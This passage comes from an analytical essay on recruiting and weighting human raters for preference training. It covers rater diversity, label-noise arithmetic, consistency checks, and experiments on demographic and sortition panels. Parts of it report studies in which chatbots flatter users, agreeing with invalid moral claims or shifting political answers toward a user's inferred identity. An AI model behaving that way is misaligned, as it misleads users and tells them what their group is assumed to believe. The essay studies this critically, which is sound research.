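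| Dataset | Who rated | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Community Alignment, a dataset whose developers sought variety across countries, showed almost no preference for more agreeable answers. Its many ties explain only part of this. With ties excluded, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, compared with about 59% in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

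Agreeing with a user can be correct, and on valid factual claims the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was about 14 points in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF and 4 in Community Alignment. Cases where the user was wrong are better evidence of flattery. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. These figures don't fit a simple link between a varied pool of raters and flattery.

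These results don't show that variety among raters prevents flattery either. The datasets differ in what people asked, which models wrote the answers and what the raters thought they were doing. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the reply they personally like, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment may have led its raters to think more explicitly about values. Community Alignment also offered four answers at a time, which the researchers split into pairs. Any of these differences could change the gap by several points. To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers would have to give the same answers and instructions to more and less varied pools.

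Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train a reward model on the labels, so they could not test whether one would learn to infer the user's identity. A dataset can have no average gap and still contain a strong shortcut if conservative raters reward conservative answers to their own prompts while another group consistently prefers to be challenged.

In theory, variety among raters can even help against shortcuts. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each rater's reward depends on some features of the text. One rater might respond to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery. If every rater cares about all the features that matter, and no irrelevant feature sways all of them, the features they share are the right ones to keep. The paper proves that a method can recover these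 shared features if raters vary enough and the reward is linear in the features. In a narrow pool where everyone rewards length, length would look essential. But the method needs labels grouped by rater, and pooling discards that information.

### How finished chatbots react to identity

Recent studies of chatbots show the behaviour that the shortcut would produce, although they can't show whether the raters caused it. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on news about 450 American policy questions. In some runs, the researchers also told the models that the user belonged to one of nine political types, such as "Committed Conservatives". In others, the user gave an opinion but no identity. A panel of three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, rated the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far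 right).

All 13 models moved towards the politics they associated with the label, even when the user had expressed no view. The most responsive, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, moved by up to 9 points to the right or 7 to the left. The models that reacted most to labels tended to react least to stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was among the least affected by labels and the most affected by opinions. Models therefore seem to learn to agree with a user's stated opinions partly separately from learning to guess what people like that user would say.

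A rater-detecting shortcut could explain the second habit, but so could ordinary pre-training, since a model can learn from news articles how committed conservatives tend to vote. Fu and colleagues tested only finished models. Comparing the same models before and after preference training would show whether the raters' labels contributed to the habit. The prompt also specified that the reply was for a user with this background, which could reasonably count as a request to tailor it.

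*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people instead of labels. Thirty-eight students talked with a chatbot for two weeks, and the researchers then gave several models either the conversations or a short profile drawn from them. Profiles increased excessive agreement in personal advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Some models became more agreeable even after a long synthetic conversation unrelated to the user, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the user's identity.

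Political explanations, by contrast, moved towards a participant's views only when the model had predicted those views accurately, which GPT-4.1 Mini did for 71% of participants and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. This resembles the shortcut more closely than general agreeableness does, because the model has to infer a person's views before it can adapt to them.

### When fitting the answer to the user is legitimate

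Users may want a model to adapt to them. In the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite favourites, a policy that treated everyone the same could give people an average of at most 0.5. A policy that followed a clue to the user's group would give them an average of 0.9 if the clue was right 90% of the time. Similarly, a medical expert who gets a technical answer and a patient who gets a plain one are both better off than if they both got a compromise between the two.

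Factual questions are different, because a false claim about a vaccine doesn't become true for users who believe it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider it appropriate to agree with a valid claim or a genuine preference, but not with a user who needs correcting. Political questions are harder, since people can disagree about them without anyone having the facts wrong. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when a model mirrors a user's views too much is itself a value judgment.

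It also matters whether the user told the chatbot what she wanted or the chatbot guessed. When Fu and colleagues described a user as a committed conservative and had her argue for a left-leaning position, two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, moved almost 7 points to the right, giving the stereotype more weight than her own words. A developer who deliberately gives a reward model the rater's identity can check for such errors and let users correct their profiles. If the reward model learns to infer identity by accident, neither the developer nor users may know that there is anything to correct.

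Someone who asks about the Bumiputera privileges in Malay would presumably welcome a reply in Malay, but not necessarily an argument for keeping the privileges, chosen because most Malay respondents favour them. The figure in the Merdeka Center survey was 73%, so more than a quarter of the people who received that argument would not share its view. The rest would hear only the side they already supported, though the chatbot might have argued for equal treatment if they had written in English.

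## When more varied raters add information and when they add noise

A reward model can learn to recognise raters only if different groups tend to give different labels. Those differences are also the reason for recruiting a broad pool. Whether they make the labels more useful depends on how many raters the developer can pay and what she wants the labels to measure.

### The trade-off in a simple case

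The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer wants to know how harmful, on average, a population considers an answer. She asks n people to rate it on a ten-point scale and takes the mean of their scores.

If all n come from one group, her estimate has a bias b, which is the gap between that group's average and the population's. People in the same group also differ from one another, partly because they make slips, and w² is the variance of their scores. If she draws raters at random from the whole population instead, the bias disappears. But the groups' averages vary around the population's average with variance g², and this variation now enters her sample. The expected squared errors are

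narrow pool: b² + w²/n

broad pool: (w² + g²)/n

Hiring more people from the same group shrinks w²/n but leaves b² as it was. In the broad pool, the whole error shrinks as n grows. Because w²/n appears in both formulas, it drops out of the comparison, and the broad pool has the smaller error when

n > g²/b²

With g = 1 and b = 0.5, the broad pool is better when it has more than four raters. The table also sets w to 1.

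| Raters | Squared error, narrow pool | Squared error, broad pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

These numbers favor the narrow pool because they describe a group whose views are closer to the population average than most groups' views are. If the developer picked a group at random, with probability proportional to its size, b² would equal g² on average and the threshold would fall to one rater. To do better, she has to know which group is typical, which she can hardly learn without asking the other groups.

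The developer can also improve on a random draw by recruiting from each group in proportion to its size. If opinions vary equally within each group, the error is w²/n, which is smaller than the narrow pool's for any n large enough to fill the quotas. The extra variance of a broad pool therefore comes from chance in which raters are drawn, and quotas remove it if she has chosen the groups that differ on the question.

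All of this assumes that the population's average is worth knowing. On the Malaysian question, answers on a scale from "abolish the privileges" to "keep them all" might average near the middle even if hardly anyone held a moderate view.

### When each item gets only a few labels

Preference datasets usually have between one and five labels per item, which is close to the threshold in the example, so a broad pool could easily do worse on a single pair. But the reward model learns from thousands of pairs and generalizes across similar ones. If 200 prompts about the Bumiputera privileges each get one label from a different person, the reward model's estimate of how people judge such answers draws on about 200 raters, to the extent that the prompts are alike. With the numbers above, the narrow pool's squared error would be 0.255, nearly all of it bias, and the broad pool's would be 0.01.

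The between-group part of the error depends on the number of raters, so if ten raters labelled all 200 prompts, it would shrink only tenfold. Some of that benefit would also be lost if the reward model learned a shortcut for detecting raters, because it would then learn separately from each group it distinguished.

Small numbers of raters do more harm when a developer settles each item separately, by taking the majority label or discarding items on which raters disagree. Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues (2022), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, measured how many items this could affect. They sampled 990 conversations between people and a chatbot and recruited 96 raters in India and the United States. Forty of them judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation, answering "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" to 24 questions about it. The raters split almost evenly on about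 a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side.

Three raters drawn from an evenly split population will all agree one time in four, and five raters will all agree one time in sixteen. A developer with three labels per conversation would therefore mistake many contested conversations for settled ones, labeling some safe and others unsafe by chance. Keeping only the unanimous items would not remove these conversations.

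### The cost of random flips

Label noise has a price that the developer can calculate if the errors are random. Let e be the share of labels that come out reversed. When 60% of raters prefer answer A and a quarter of the labels flip, only 55% of the labels favour A. It takes about 100 labels to be reasonably sure that a 60% lead isn't chance, and about 400 for a 55% lead. In general, for pairs on which opinion is fairly close, flips multiply the number of labels needed by about

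1 / (1 − 2e)²

| Labels flipped | Agreement between two raters with the same preference | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 75% | 2 times |
| 25% | 63% | 4 times |
| 30% | 58% | 6 times |
| 40% | 52% | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The middle column can be used to interpret published agreement rates. If the 37% disagreement that Slocum and colleagues cite for Anthropic's comparisons were all noise, it would correspond to a flip rate of about 25% and require four times as much data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) treats disagreement as noise in this way. It notes that raters typically agree 60% to 75% of the time, and imitates this by mislabelling a quarter of its training pairs at random. This kind of experiment shows how a training method handles labelling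 mistakes, but it doesn't simulate raters who sincerely prefer the other answer.

#### Correcting for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, she can correct the loss for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) studies this approach, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss for the label as given − e × loss for the label reversed) / (1 − 2e)

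When e, the share of flipped labels, is 25%, the label as given gets a weight of 1.5 and its reverse a weight of −0.5. On average, this restores the score gap that the flips had shrunk. It doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because each label, including the wrong ones, now has a larger effect on the score.

Correcting for flipped labels goes badly wrong when raters disagree because their values conflict. Suppose 75% of raters sincerely prefer A, 25% sincerely prefer B, and the developer mistakes the second group's labels for flipped ones. The corrected loss then treats A as everyone's choice and puts no upper limit on the reward gap between A and B, whereas an uncorrected loss would have kept the gap at 1.1.

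#### How much flipping training survives

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly reversed labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models on the results. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. At the lower figure, a model that had been right on 70% of pairs would drop to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

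Their explanation fits the arithmetic of flipped labels. As they reversed more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but most stayed on the correct side of it. They also found that a tenth of a dataset was often enough to do well on a general benchmark. If flipped labels raise the number of labels needed sixfold, a developer who started with ten times as many as she needed still has enough.

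The policy may degrade more than the reward model's accuracy suggests, because smaller reward gaps change the policy less. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a small model trained by DPO on clean labels won 50% of comparisons against others trained the same way. In three conditions with flipped labels, the win rates were 46%, 42% and 34.5%.

Noise in real preference data is also uneven across prompts. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and estimated noise in public datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%. An average flip rate of 25% could mean no flipped labels on half the prompts and random labels on the other half, where collecting more labels would add no information.

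### Telling value conflict from noise

#### Asking the same person again

Let a be the rate at which two different raters agree about an item, and s the rate at which one rater agrees with herself when she sees it again. If all the disagreement is noise, the two rates are equal, because another person's label predicts hers as well as her own earlier label does. If each rater always repeats her choice, s is 100%. In between, the share of the variation in labels that comes from stable differences between people is

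(s − a) / (1 − a)

Suppose raters agree with one another 65% of the time and with themselves 85% of the time. Stable differences between raters then account for 57% of their disagreement. Based on the 85% figure, slips raised the number of labels the developer needed by only about 40%. If she used the 65% figure to measure noise instead, she would wrongly conclude that slips had more than tripled that number.

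Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20, a rater who would give the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could score anywhere from about 62% to 98%, so 20 repeats are enough to identify raters who click at random but not to rank the careful ones.

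Few published datasets contain such repeats. Aroyo and colleagues ran their study again after four months, and 19 raters took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, one of them 3,199 times. Raters who judged more of the same conversations twice had more chances to contradict themselves, but the spread still suggests that a few people may produce much of the noise. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a public release of 990 conversations and 173 raters, the same number of different people as in the two rounds, and marks 13 of them as unreliable.

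Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' replies. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these, the prompt and the reply were exactly the same. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 gave no basis for a preference, as with a polite greeting. This kind of noise uses up the budget but otherwise does little damage to what a model learns about contested questions.

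#### The 18.6% figure

In the same paper's best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That figure would be alarming if it measured the effect of carelessness, but its size and meaning are both somewhat misleading.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate 150 prompts for harmfulness. Using these ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether most of them put the harm above 50 out of 100. Seventeen verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent raters therefore appears to have changed 11.3% of the verdicts. The figure reaches about 18.6% only if the two counts are added together.

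The consistency measure compares how much each person's scores vary among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary among prompts picked at random from all those she rated. A low ratio counts as consistent. The measure doesn't use repeated items, and Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from harmless to clearly dangerous. A careful rater who distinguished a mild question about self-harm from a severe one would therefore look inconsistent, while one who gave every prompt on the theme a 90 would look reliable. This could partly explain the finding that "consistent" raters are stricter.

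On the same measure, raters' age, race, education, income and politics explained almost none of their inconsistency. Inconsistency varied more between themes than between people. If this also holds for repeat labels, recruiting raters from more groups increases the variation between groups without bringing in less consistent raters.

#### Noise that everyone shares

Labeling the same item twice will not reveal an influence that is present both times. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under sustained strain, for example from long periods of reviewing distressing material, may start to reward different answers. They offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for auditing models, but have not measured the effect. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderators, with less from people who compare chatbots' answers.

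Their analysis is useful whatever the size of the effect. The label for a pair reflects an average over the states that raters were in when they judged it. If the effects of those states vary independently around an undisturbed judgment, they behave like random noise, and more labels average them out. If strain is common and always shifts judgments in the same direction, more labels don't remove the shift, and it becomes part of b, as defined above.

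Conditions that affect raters together also reduce the information each additional rater adds. By a standard formula, n raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ (rho) carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 raters carry as much information as about 17 independent ones, and no pool, however large, can carry more than 20 would. Raters who vary in age and politics but work the same shifts for one contractor may therefore provide less independent information than their variety suggests. A developer could check whether working conditions affect ratings by having the same people rate the same items under different conditions.

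#### Comparing groups

Stable disagreement can come from value conflict or from unclear instructions, and comparing groups helps to separate the two. If raters agree much more within groups than across them, the disagreement follows group lines. Aroyo and colleagues compared the full sets of answers from every pair of raters. Women's answers resembled one another and differed significantly from men's, while men's answers varied a great deal. American raters were more alike than Indian raters. Raters from the two recruitment platforms did not differ significantly.

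These distances make two people who tick "safe" nearly every time look alike, whatever their reasons. They also don't show whether women and men had different values or understood "unsafe" differently. To find out, a developer can check whether the groups disagree mainly on items where the rating depends on how a particular word is read, or rewrite the instructions and see whether the disagreement goes away.

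Wording can also change individual judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. One person rated a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls 100 for harm, but rated an equivalent request 0. Across three such pairs, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Labels that change with a prompt's phrasing are poor evidence of a conviction, even if the rater would repeat them for the same phrasing.

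#### Dividing up the variance

A statistical model can estimate several sources of variation together. It might treat each score as the sum of four parts: how harmful the prompt is in general, how strict the rater is in general, how this rater differs from others on this prompt, and any slip the rater made. Value conflict over particular questions belongs in the third part. If each person rates each prompt only once, the model can't separate the third part from the fourth, so this method also needs people to rate the same prompt more than once.

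Many simpler models give each rater a single number for reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, objects that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. In a broad pool, a model that estimates reliability from agreement with other raters can also wrongly score someone with unusual values as careless and give her labels less weight.

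Li and colleagues used a series of models to break down the variance in harm ratings. Prompt features explained 27%, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the model included interactions between traits. Raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. The researchers note that the design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation is between prompts.

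Varied recruitment can still matter when the share of variance is only 7%, because a small share can go with large differences between groups. Suppose 73% of one half of a country and 35% of the other half support a policy. Group membership would explain only about 15% of the variance in individual answers, yet a pool drawn from the first group would show a clear majority in favour, while a pool drawn from the second would show a clear majority against.

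### What the ratings are for

The error formulas treat the population's average as the target, but a developer may have a different one. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's own judgment to cases she has no time to consider, supply evidence, or have authority to decide. Evidence about facts calls for different raters than evidence about a community's views.

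| Role | Coyne's example | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Whether the chatbot should sound excited or neutral | People who judge as the developer would | As error |
| Evidence about facts | Whether a medication dose is right | People who know the subject | As error by somebody |
| Evidence about views | Whether it is offensive to repeat words from popular songs | A representative sample | As part of what is being measured |
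| Authority | Whether to take a stance on a political controversy | A random, representative group | As a dispute to settle by a fair rule |

Under the extension model, b is the gap between a pool and the developer, so it is almost zero for a pool chosen to agree with her. Raters with other views add variance and may add bias, and hiring more of them doesn't help. OpenAI's approach to InstructGPT fits this model, since it counted against applicants if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That choice makes sense if the target is the developer's views, so anyone who objects to it is objecting to the target.

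When raters judge facts, variety helps if different groups make different mistakes, because those mistakes partly cancel. Variety doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares, and a few pharmacists will judge a dose better than a cross-section of the public. When raters judge harms and the people at risk make up 5% of a representative pool, the average will barely reflect what those people know. Coyne calls it self-defeating to recruit people for the range of harms they can detect and then average their judgments away.

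The calculation at the start of this section applies best when ratings are used as evidence about a community's views. The pool of raters should then resemble the community, and the developer should keep the share of raters on each side, since that split is a fact about the community. Screening raters for agreement with one another, or with the developer's own answers, would remove some of the people whose views she wants to measure.

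Authority differs from all of these because there is no correct answer for the raters to estimate. Their decision settles the matter, provided they were fairly chosen and the developer has agreed to be bound by it. A narrow pool would lack this authority even if its average matched the public's. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or discounting raters who contradict themselves, which is sensible if the labels are measurements. It is harder to justify when the raters are making a decision, because nobody tests voters for consistency before counting their votes. In the harm ratings, the less consistent raters were also more permissive, so excluding them would have favoured the stricter raters.

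Raters can disagree because they are unsure whose standard to apply. Coyne notes that OpenAI told its raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One rater might apply company policy, another her own conscience and a third her guess about public opinion. Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree. It probably affects a broad pool more, because its members' standards differ more from each other and from the company's. The remedy is to ask a more exact question, such as whether most people would find an answer offensive or whether the system should be able to give it.

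Coyne recommends using different raters and instructions for each quality. For a reply about the Bumiputera privileges, the developer could set the tone herself and ask specialists whether the reply describes Malaysia's constitution correctly. A representative group could decide whether the chatbot should take a side, though someone would first have to decide whether the group should represent Malaysians or all the chatbot's users. The developer must still combine the results into one reward, and Coyne leaves open how much each should count. He observes that the weights, too, could come from the developer, from evidence, or from people with the authority to set them.

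## Experiments that changed who rates or how disagreement is handled

Coyne's advice to pick different raters for different questions is worth following only if changing the raters changes the finished model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this by training the same models on ratings from different social groups. In a separate experiment, they kept the raters fixed and varied how they combined conflicting ratings.

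### Training on one group's ratings

The researchers recruited raters in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, and kept 1,095 after dropping about a quarter for rushing or failing attention checks. Each rater scored five items, each consisting of a prompt and one answer, from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 items, with about three raters per item. All the prompts were about gender. A model without safety filters wrote the answers, and the researchers sometimes told it to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the raters saw a wide range of views.

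The groups rated answers differently, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. That 18% is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 40% chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man would have about a 35% chance. If a liberal had a 40% chance of finding an answer emotionally aware, a conservative would have about a 46% chance. If a White rater had a 40% chance of finding it emotionally aware, a Black rater would have about a 49% chance.

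The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on an equal number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and judged whether they showed emotional awareness.

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference, averaged over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
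| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

All three differences are statistically significant, so the choice of raters did affect the models. The effects are small. A difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in a hundred counted as emotionally aware.

Ali and colleagues call these differences improvements, which assumes that GPT-4o-mini's standard is the right one. Two experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but that doesn't show whether Black raters would find the model trained on White raters' judgments more emotionally aware. Black raters had scored the original answers higher on emotional awareness than White raters had, so the two groups evidently apply different standards. The researchers would have needed new ratings from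 both groups to learn whether either model serves either group better.

Raters within a group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters. The case for a narrow pool assumes that its raters want roughly the same thing, but recruiting by a single demographic trait did not produce such a pool here. The researchers give no alpha for women and men together, so their figures don't show how much disagreement mixing them would have added.

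### Five ways of treating disagreement

On average across the five qualities, raters gave the same item different scores 85.3% of the time. This overstates the conflict, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different scores. If three raters each gave the most common score 53% of the time, all three would give it on only about 15% of items.

Ali and colleagues made five versions of the toxicity data, trained all seven models on each, and compared their toxicity with that of the untrained models. They don't state how large each version was, so the third column gives the sizes implied by their overall counts.

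| Treatment | What it keeps | Scores left, roughly | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rater's score | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average | The mean score for each item, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common score, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rating | The first rater's score | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only items on which every rater gave the same score | 260 | 0.039 |

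Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority vote did, and by about six times as much as requiring full consensus. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information and that filtering it out weakens training.

The full-consensus result is the weakest support for this conclusion, because that filter left about a twentieth as many scores as the full data. Training may have used even fewer, since DPO needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and can't use a prompt if only one of its answers remains after filtering. Items on which everyone agrees may also be unusual in other ways, such as being blatantly offensive. A developer would need to train on 260 random items, with all their ratings, to find out how much of the loss came from the smaller dataset alone.

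Averaging each item's ratings left the same number of scores as taking one rating per item, but it reduced toxicity by 0.229 instead of 0.146, nearly as much as training on the full data did. The amount of training data therefore can't explain the whole pattern, and something in each item's second and third ratings helped.

Averaging may remove something other than value conflict. A mean of three scores is steadier than one score even if raters differ only by accident, because independent errors partly cancel. The study's design also created disagreement that averaging reduces. Each rater saw five of the 1,761 items, so the two answers in a preference pair nearly always had different raters. If a strict rater gave one answer a 4 for toxicity and a lenient rater gave the other a 2, the gap might reflect the raters more than the answers. A rater's strictness is stable, so asking the same rater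 again wouldn't expose it, but it is little evidence of which answer is more toxic.

Averaging also discards disagreement, since scores of 3, 3 and 3 and scores of 1, 3 and 5 both become a 3. It still performed about as well as keeping every rating, when it should have done clearly worse if the spread of opinion had been valuable to training. The result supports the more modest conclusion that a dissenting score helps to locate the average.

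Majority vote did little better than one rating per item, probably because it often ends up using just one rating. When two raters differ, or three raters choose three different points on the scale, there is no majority and the tie-break picks one of their scores at random. Majority voting would work quite differently on a two-way choice with many raters, so the 53% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of majority voting.

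The starting models also matter because all seven had been stripped of their safety restrictions, which left plenty of toxicity to remove. A model can also become less toxic by giving bland answers or refusing to answer. The raters had scored helpfulness, but the researchers did not check whether the trained models stayed helpful. Scores on a general-knowledge test showed no consistent pattern across the five treatments. Training on the full-consensus data lowered one model's score by 5.5 percentage points and raised another's by 1.3.

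Ali and colleagues also merged the toxicity and emotional-awareness data into one training set. Models trained on the mixture reduced toxicity by 0.159, about a third less than models trained on toxicity alone, and were no more emotionally aware than models trained on either quality separately. As with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, mixing two criteria weakened performance on one of them. The same people rated both halves of the mixture, so this kind of loss can occur without raters holding different values.

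### A panel chosen by lot

Testing a representative pool requires labels from many kinds of people and a record of who gave each one. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected such labels in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts. They were asked to discuss something that reflected their values in two of their six conversations, and something people around them would argue about in two others.

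Up to four models replied to each opening prompt, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 and gave no guidance on what makes a reply good. The American and British participants included samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The whole dataset leans White, Western and educated, though, and all the participants speak English.

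Before the conversations, participants also rated how much various qualities mattered to them in a chatbot. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness received average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. Even this varied group therefore agreed on several qualities, but it disagreed about whether people's differing values should influence the model.

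In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to imitate a citizens' assembly. Sortition means choosing people by lot, usually within quotas so that the group resembles the population. The researchers based their quotas on American statistics for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then used a published algorithm to design a lottery over all panels of 145 raters that met the quotas. The algorithm made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, so that members of rare groups were not shut out.

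They used this lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel" they drew one panel and trained only on its members' labels. For the "soft panel" they kept everyone's labels but weighted each rater by her chance of selection. Before applying any weights, both methods counted each rater equally, no matter how many labels she had supplied. The comparison models were trained on all of PRISM without weights, or on the dataset's own representative American sample.

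Sana and colleagues judged the results using a list of 75 rules for chatbots that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The last column below gives each model's Borda count, here the share of its comparisons with the other four models that it won. The estimates of how often training used each preference pair are based on the number of training steps, which was the same for every trained model.

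| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | Raters | Preference pairs | Uses of each pair, roughly | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 0.615 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 0.530 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 0.501 |
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 0.482 |
| No preference training | none | none | none | 0.372 |

The order was the same for two smaller models. The hard panel, with a tenth of the data, beat the full pool in 61.8% of direct comparisons.

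But demographic balance is unlikely to explain most of the hard panel's lead. Sana and colleagues proved that the soft panel's training objective equals the hard panel's objective averaged over every panel the lottery could produce. If balance were responsible for the lead, the soft panel should have shared most of it, but it beat the full pool only 52% of the time. That 52% is also the cleanest estimate of the effect of balance, since the soft-panel and full-pool models used the same labels and differed only in how those labels were weighted, which included giving each rater an equal voice.

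The hard panel differed from the full pool in several other ways. Because the number of training steps was fixed, each of its preference pairs came up about 20 times instead of twice, and the ranking of the trained models follows the amount of repetition. Sana and colleagues noticed that the smaller datasets had changed the models' parameters more, so they retrained both small-data models for fewer steps to match the amount of change, and the ranking stayed the same. But the retraining still used each of the hard panel's pairs about 12 times and each of the American sample's about 7 times, so it doesn't rule out repetition as a cause of the ranking.

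The hard panel may also have done well by chance. The researchers drew only one panel, and their confidence intervals cover uncertainty in GPT-5.2's rankings but not in which 145 people the lottery selected. They also trained no model on 145 raters drawn without quotas, so it's hard to say whether the hard panel did well because it was representative or because it was small.

PRISM participants rated replies to their own prompts, so choosing raters also meant choosing topics. Kirk and colleagues found that the topics people raised varied with their backgrounds. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing every rater's items from one common set.

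The experiment is also weaker evidence about variety than its title might suggest. The full pool came from all over the world, but the test was a set of American rules, so a pool closer to American demographics ought to do better. The panel matched Americans only in demographics, since 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's American group and most of the others came from Britain or elsewhere. On a test built from Malaysian or Nigerian rules, the same panel could have done worse than the full pool.

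### Limits set by the answers on offer

Changing the raters can change the labels only where the answers differ in ways that the raters care about. This was a starting point for Community Alignment, the five-country dataset by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in which raters chose among four answers. According to Ali and colleagues, Zhang and Milli's team compared 21 leading language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's. The team therefore proposed ways of sampling more varied answers.

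If a model defends the Bumiputera privileges in 98 of every 100 answers, only about 39 of 1,000 random pairs of its answers will contain one answer from each side. In almost all the others, both answers defend the privileges, so a rater who wants equal treatment can only choose the defence she dislikes less, and her choice will probably depend on length, tone or clarity. Even if raters split evenly on the 39 pairs, a developer could conclude only that support for each side lies somewhere between about a third and two thirds.

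A broad pool and a narrow pool could then produce very similar labels, although their members disagree strongly. Offering four answers at a time only raises the share of comparisons that contain both sides from about 4% to about 8%. Asking outright for different positions helps much more. Ali and colleagues did something like this with instructions to answer as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. PRISM's opening turns had some variety because the replies came from different models, but after the first turn both replies came from the participant's favourite model, and their scores were closer together.

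If raters see near-identical answers, any experiment on the choice of raters would understate how much that choice matters. A developer who pays for a broad pool of raters but shows them such answers learns mainly about their views on style.

### Whether a larger group gets more influence

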